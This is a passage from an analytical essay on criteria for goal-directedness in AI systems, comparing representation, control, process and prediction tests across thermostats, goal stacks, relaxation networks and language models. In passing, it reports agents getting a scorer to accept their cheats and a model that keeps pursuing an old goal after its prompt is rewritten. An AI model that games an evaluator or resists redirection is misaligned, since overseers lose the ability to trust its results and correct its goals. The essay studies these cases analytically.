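A household robot that calculates the expected utility of each errand is clearly an optimiser. NARS is harder to classify because it stores and consults goals, but considers them one at a time and acts on any operation with enough support, without looking for the plan that scores highest.

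Hopfield's network is an even harder case. The way it settles resembles a search for low energy, but no unit calculates the energy. If the links jointly represent the energy function, as one could argue, then by the same standard a bowl represents an objective for the marble that rolls to the bottom of it.

Storing a goal is also not enough. Qwen3-235B kept investing for its old goal after Menon and colleagues rewrote its system prompt. Even a goal the system consults may not produce consistent behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but they admit it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

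### Parts that redirect the rest

The control test needs some care, because altering almost any part of a system changes what happens. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises this difficulty about an earlier proposal by Flint. Flint described an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target states, and suggested checking whether someone can redirect it.

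If an engineer unplugs the household robot's left wheel, the robot drives in circles and the toys stay on the floor. This affects everything the robot does, but the wheel is not its goal system. The test must therefore require that changing the mechanism leaves the robot competent but pursuing a different goal. Replacing "tidy the toys" with "charge the battery" on a goal stack meets both conditions.

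Control is a matter of degree, since an engineer can count how many parts she has to change to redirect a system. With the stack, she changes one entry. In the network that protected old menus, she had to delete more than half of the links, and this changed only how the robot treated menus. Allen and colleagues found that stimulating one small group of neurons made sated mice behave as if they were thirsty, which is closer to the stack.

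### Processes without a manager

The process test requires only that something does the five jobs. A market can set prices without anyone in charge of them, and a machine could manage its goals in the same way. Even the network with one unit for charging and one for tidying does most of these jobs. Its biases weigh the two demands, the inhibitory link selects between them, and the settled state maintains the choice. The network also dropped tidying when someone fell asleep on the sofa.

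This test would be too strict if it required every goal to earn the system a reward. Aaron Sloman, who co-wrote the proposal about the robot nursemaid, later argued that some motives don't depend on reward. In what he called architecture-based motivation, an internal mechanism produces a motive directly when certain conditions arise, much as a reflex produces a movement. Evolution may have kept the mechanism because its motives tended to help an animal's ancestors, but the animal need not expect any benefit or receive any reward for acting on them.

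The household robot could have a mechanism that creates the goal "look behind it" whenever its camera detects an unfamiliar object. The robot might learn a lot about the house this way over the years. But it would look behind a new chair without calculating the value of learning about chairs, and it would not learn to stop if it never found anything interesting. An observer could invent a reward for looking behind things, but this would only redescribe the behaviour.

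Sloman's idea separates managing goals from maximising anything. A distributed system with many goal-managing mechanisms could generate, weigh and drop motives without any common quantity to maximise.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett is the main source of the prediction test. As *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* explains, he distinguished three ways of predicting a system. We can apply the laws of physics to its parts (the physical stance), consider what each part is for (the design stance), or treat the system as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them (the intentional stance). Switching to the intentional stance makes sense when it gives better or quicker predictions, and Dennett applied it even to thermostats.

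Under the intentional stance, a system's internal workings do not matter to whether it has goals, so a fully distributed system can have goals in the same sense as one with a goal stack. A drawback is that whether a system has goals may depend on the observer. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, 2024) summarises the stance as roughly the claim that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent.

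A common objection to the prediction test is that every behaviour fits some goal. For example, any system maximises a utility function that gives 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to everything else. Defenders of the test answer that the goal has to explain the behaviour better than a mechanical description would. Laurent Orseau and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation in small simulated worlds, favouring simpler ones. Their method classed a system that ran in circles as a device, and one that headed straight for a particular area as an agent.

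MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). To find out how far a system pursues a utility function U, they first construct a set of model policies. Each one reaches a certain level of expected utility but is otherwise as random as possible, so the set covers clumsy pursuers of U as well as perfect ones. They then find the model that best predicts the system's actual policy π, and compare it with pure guessing:

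MEG = max E[Σ (log π*(d|s) − log(1/n))]

*d* is a decision, *s* is what the system observed beforehand, *n* is the number of options, and π* is the model policy. The sum is over all decisions, E is the average when the system follows π, and the maximum is over the set of models.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way. U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

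| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, because neither pattern is likely to be an accident. The score also grows with the number of decisions. Over ten separate trials, a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time would score 1.9.

MEG gives lower scores to goals that are easier to satisfy. In a simulated grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues measured policies that were optimal for goal areas of different sizes. The score fell from 37.8 when the goal was one square to 18.9 when it was four squares long in each direction, because more policies did well by chance. When the researchers used the method to search for a utility function instead of specifying one, the score stayed between about 32 and 35, because the agent always headed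 for the nearest goal squares. A household robot might similarly score low for the goal of "a pleasant home" but high for the goal of a bare carpet.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's actions affect an outcome only through an intermediate state, the system scores at least as highly for the intermediate state as for the outcome. For example, if tidying affects the family's comfort only through the state of the floor, the robot will score at least as highly for the state of the floor as for the family's comfort. A designer therefore can't tell from the score alone which of the two they would have to edit.

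Whether researchers detect a goal also depends on what they think to measure. If they track only the toys, they will miss that a robot is steadily disposing of drawings. If they measure a language model's goal-directedness using only the text it produces, they learn little, because any policy that always acts the same way in the same situation counts as perfectly directed at its own actions.

### Changing the consequences

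Kenton and colleagues use an experiment as well as observation. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. When it chooses a direction, it goes that way 75% of the time and slips the opposite way on the ice 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and going left gets it 30% of the time. If the experimenters then put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, a mouse that is an agent will start going left once it has had a chance to learn this.

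The mouse changes direction if the ice starts to reverse most of its moves, so it seems to care where it ends up. A further experiment can test whether reaching that position is an end or only a means to getting the cheese. The experimenters deliver the cheese regardless of where the mouse is. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position was only a means.

A thermostat alone fails the basic test, because if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies that come from reinforcement learning, since a frozen policy does not adapt but retraining would change it. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process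 that creates them.

Whether a robot has a goal-governing mechanism depends on whether it learns about consequences, not on whether its goals are centralised or distributed. Suppose an engineer rewires the charging dock so that it drains the battery. A robot built from Brooks's fixed layers keeps driving to the dock, but a robot with a network of weak constraints may stop going if the network learns.

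The test also shows how a system can have an aim that none of its parts has. In actor-critic learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor picks the action the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues model the actor as trying only to follow the critic's advice, and the critic as trying only to make accurate estimates. At this level there are two agents, and neither aims to get more reward. In a less detailed description, the pair is one agent that tries to influence the world to get reward. Both descriptions are accurate, so the number of agents depends partly on how much detail the modeller includes.

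MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton's method depends too much on the modeller's choices. It needs someone to label certain variables as mechanisms, meaning the rules by which other variables behave. In the mouse example, the method finds an agent only if these labels are included, although the situation is essentially the same without them. MEG avoids this problem and gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes or no. But it describes behaviour only in the conditions the system actually meets, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like Kenton's could help distinguish true goals from ones that merely correlate with them.

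Neither method requires looking inside the system, but behaviour alone can be ambiguous. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a grid towards a goal square and compared its moves with the best ones. The model did worse in larger and more cluttered grids, which could mean that it pursued the goal less or only that it was less able to find the way. The researchers therefore also examined its internal representations, though they note that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such agents.

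*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that it is also hard to tell from a model's internal activity where goal-directedness begins and ends. The paper recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes using interventions to distinguish the appearance of a goal from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about it. An engineer might disturb the household robot's suspected goal store. If the robot wanders off and never returns to the toys, she has probably disrupted something that held the goal. If it soon recovers, something else must have preserved the goal, and she can look for it. A robot that merely bumps toys into a corner while driving around would have no such store to disturb.

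### Seven systems

The table applies the four tests to systems from simple to complex.

| System | Representation | Control | Process | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | a setting | yes, the dial | no | little gain |
| Goal stack | yes | yes | all but weighing | yes |
| NARS | yes, many goals | no | yes | partly |
| Subsumption robot | no | by adding a layer | partly | in familiar conditions |
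| Relaxation network | no | not if it is large | yes | probably |
| Language model | in the prompt | in some models | partly | depends on the task |
| Group of agents | in prompts and messages | perhaps a shared scorer | yes | sometimes |

A system can have a single point that controls everything it does and still do almost no goal management. A thermostat is an example, and in this respect it is the opposite of Loosemore's machine. One dial controls all its behavior, but people choose its only goal and decide when to change it. Dennett's intentional stance works on a thermostat, but describing it as having a goal is no shorter and predicts no more than saying "the heater comes on below 20 degrees."

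NARS has settings that affect every decision, such as the threshold for acting on a goal. Lowering this threshold would make the household robot more likely to act on its goals of charging, answering and tidying, without directing it towards any one of them. NARS therefore fails the control test, even though its designer can influence every decision.

In a subsumption robot, an engineer can add a layer above all the others that replaces their commands to the wheels. Whether this counts as control is debatable, because she is installing a new mechanism rather than finding an existing one. The process cell is also only partly filled, since the designer weighed the robot's needs in advance by ordering the layers.

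Whether a single part of a relaxation network can control its behavior depends on the network's size. In the network with two main units, raising one bias is enough to send the robot to the dock. In the machine Loosemore described, each constraint has too little influence to determine behavior alone. But his 2015 version also includes a check on the machine's plans whose result is always final, so for anything the check covers, an engineer would again have one place to change.

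Language models respond differently to a rewritten system prompt, which redirected GPT-5.1 but not Qwen3-235B. The causal test is also hard to apply to them, because a trained model's weights are as fixed as those of any frozen policy, but the model can change its plan when it reads that the dock now drains the battery.

The evidence for the group cells comes mainly from OpenAI's agents in July 2026. An observer who assumed that these agents wanted the scorer to accept their cheats would have predicted much of what they did for days, but would have been wrong about many of the agents that did not join the attack. Changing the scorer might have redirected them all at once, but nobody tested this.

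### Must there be one fixed goal?

Some of these cells matter more if every advanced AI has to contain a fixed goal in its outermost loop. Such an AI would repeatedly observe the world, search for the action that best serves the goal, and take that action. Everything in it except the goal could learn and change.

Critics have challenged the assumption that intelligence needs such a loop. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* credits Rohin Shah with the first widely read work in AI alignment to question whether goals are inevitable. Shah accepted that an agent that searches for the highest-scoring action will usually seem goal-directed. But he pointed out that many people are goal-directed too, even though their brains contain no built-in goal for choosing actions.

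One answer is that engineers do write a fixed objective into the loop that trains the system. But Hubinger and colleagues stress that this loop is outside the finished product. Once training ends, the system's actions no longer depend on the training objective. The system may have learned its own objective, which may differ from the original, or a collection of habits that involves no search.

Defenders of the picture can also reply that a change in behaviour doesn't prove that the goal has changed, as with the robot that put the child's drawings in a different place each day. But any series of actions fits some goal, so the proposed goal also has to predict what the robot will do next.

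The pressure argument is a third answer, but it concerns whether a system's choices become consistent, which could happen without any part of the system storing a goal. Shah's challenge therefore succeeds against the claim that a fixed goal in an outer loop is inevitable, but it does not show that such designs are unlikely, since an engineer can build one on purpose.

### Loosemore's name for it

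Loosemore's arrangement passes the process test for a goal management system, but it fails the representation test because no part of it would need to contain a statement of its goals. Two people could disagree about whether it is a goal management system and still expect the machine to do the same things in every situation, because they would be disagreeing about what the word "system" means.

Other disagreements would show up in experiments. If a few modules govern the machine's motives, altering them should make it competently pursue a different goal. If its motives are spread across thousands of constraints, small alterations should have almost no effect, and larger ones should have effects that are hard to confine. The two views would also lead to different predictions about whether a goal returns after damage and how many examples it takes to retrain one.

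Shah raised a related doubt about whether definitions based on the intentional stance could help us much in understanding the risks of AI, though he thought they captured reasonably well what people mean by goals. A household robot could pass the prediction test even if its owners couldn't correct it, because they could know that its goal is a clear floor without knowing what to change.

Loosemore's term "goal management system" is most misleading about where an engineer would change a goal. In a logical AI, the engineer would do so in the goal management system. Loosemore's own design would have a system with the same name, but an engineer could not go there to change a goal, which he considered an advantage.
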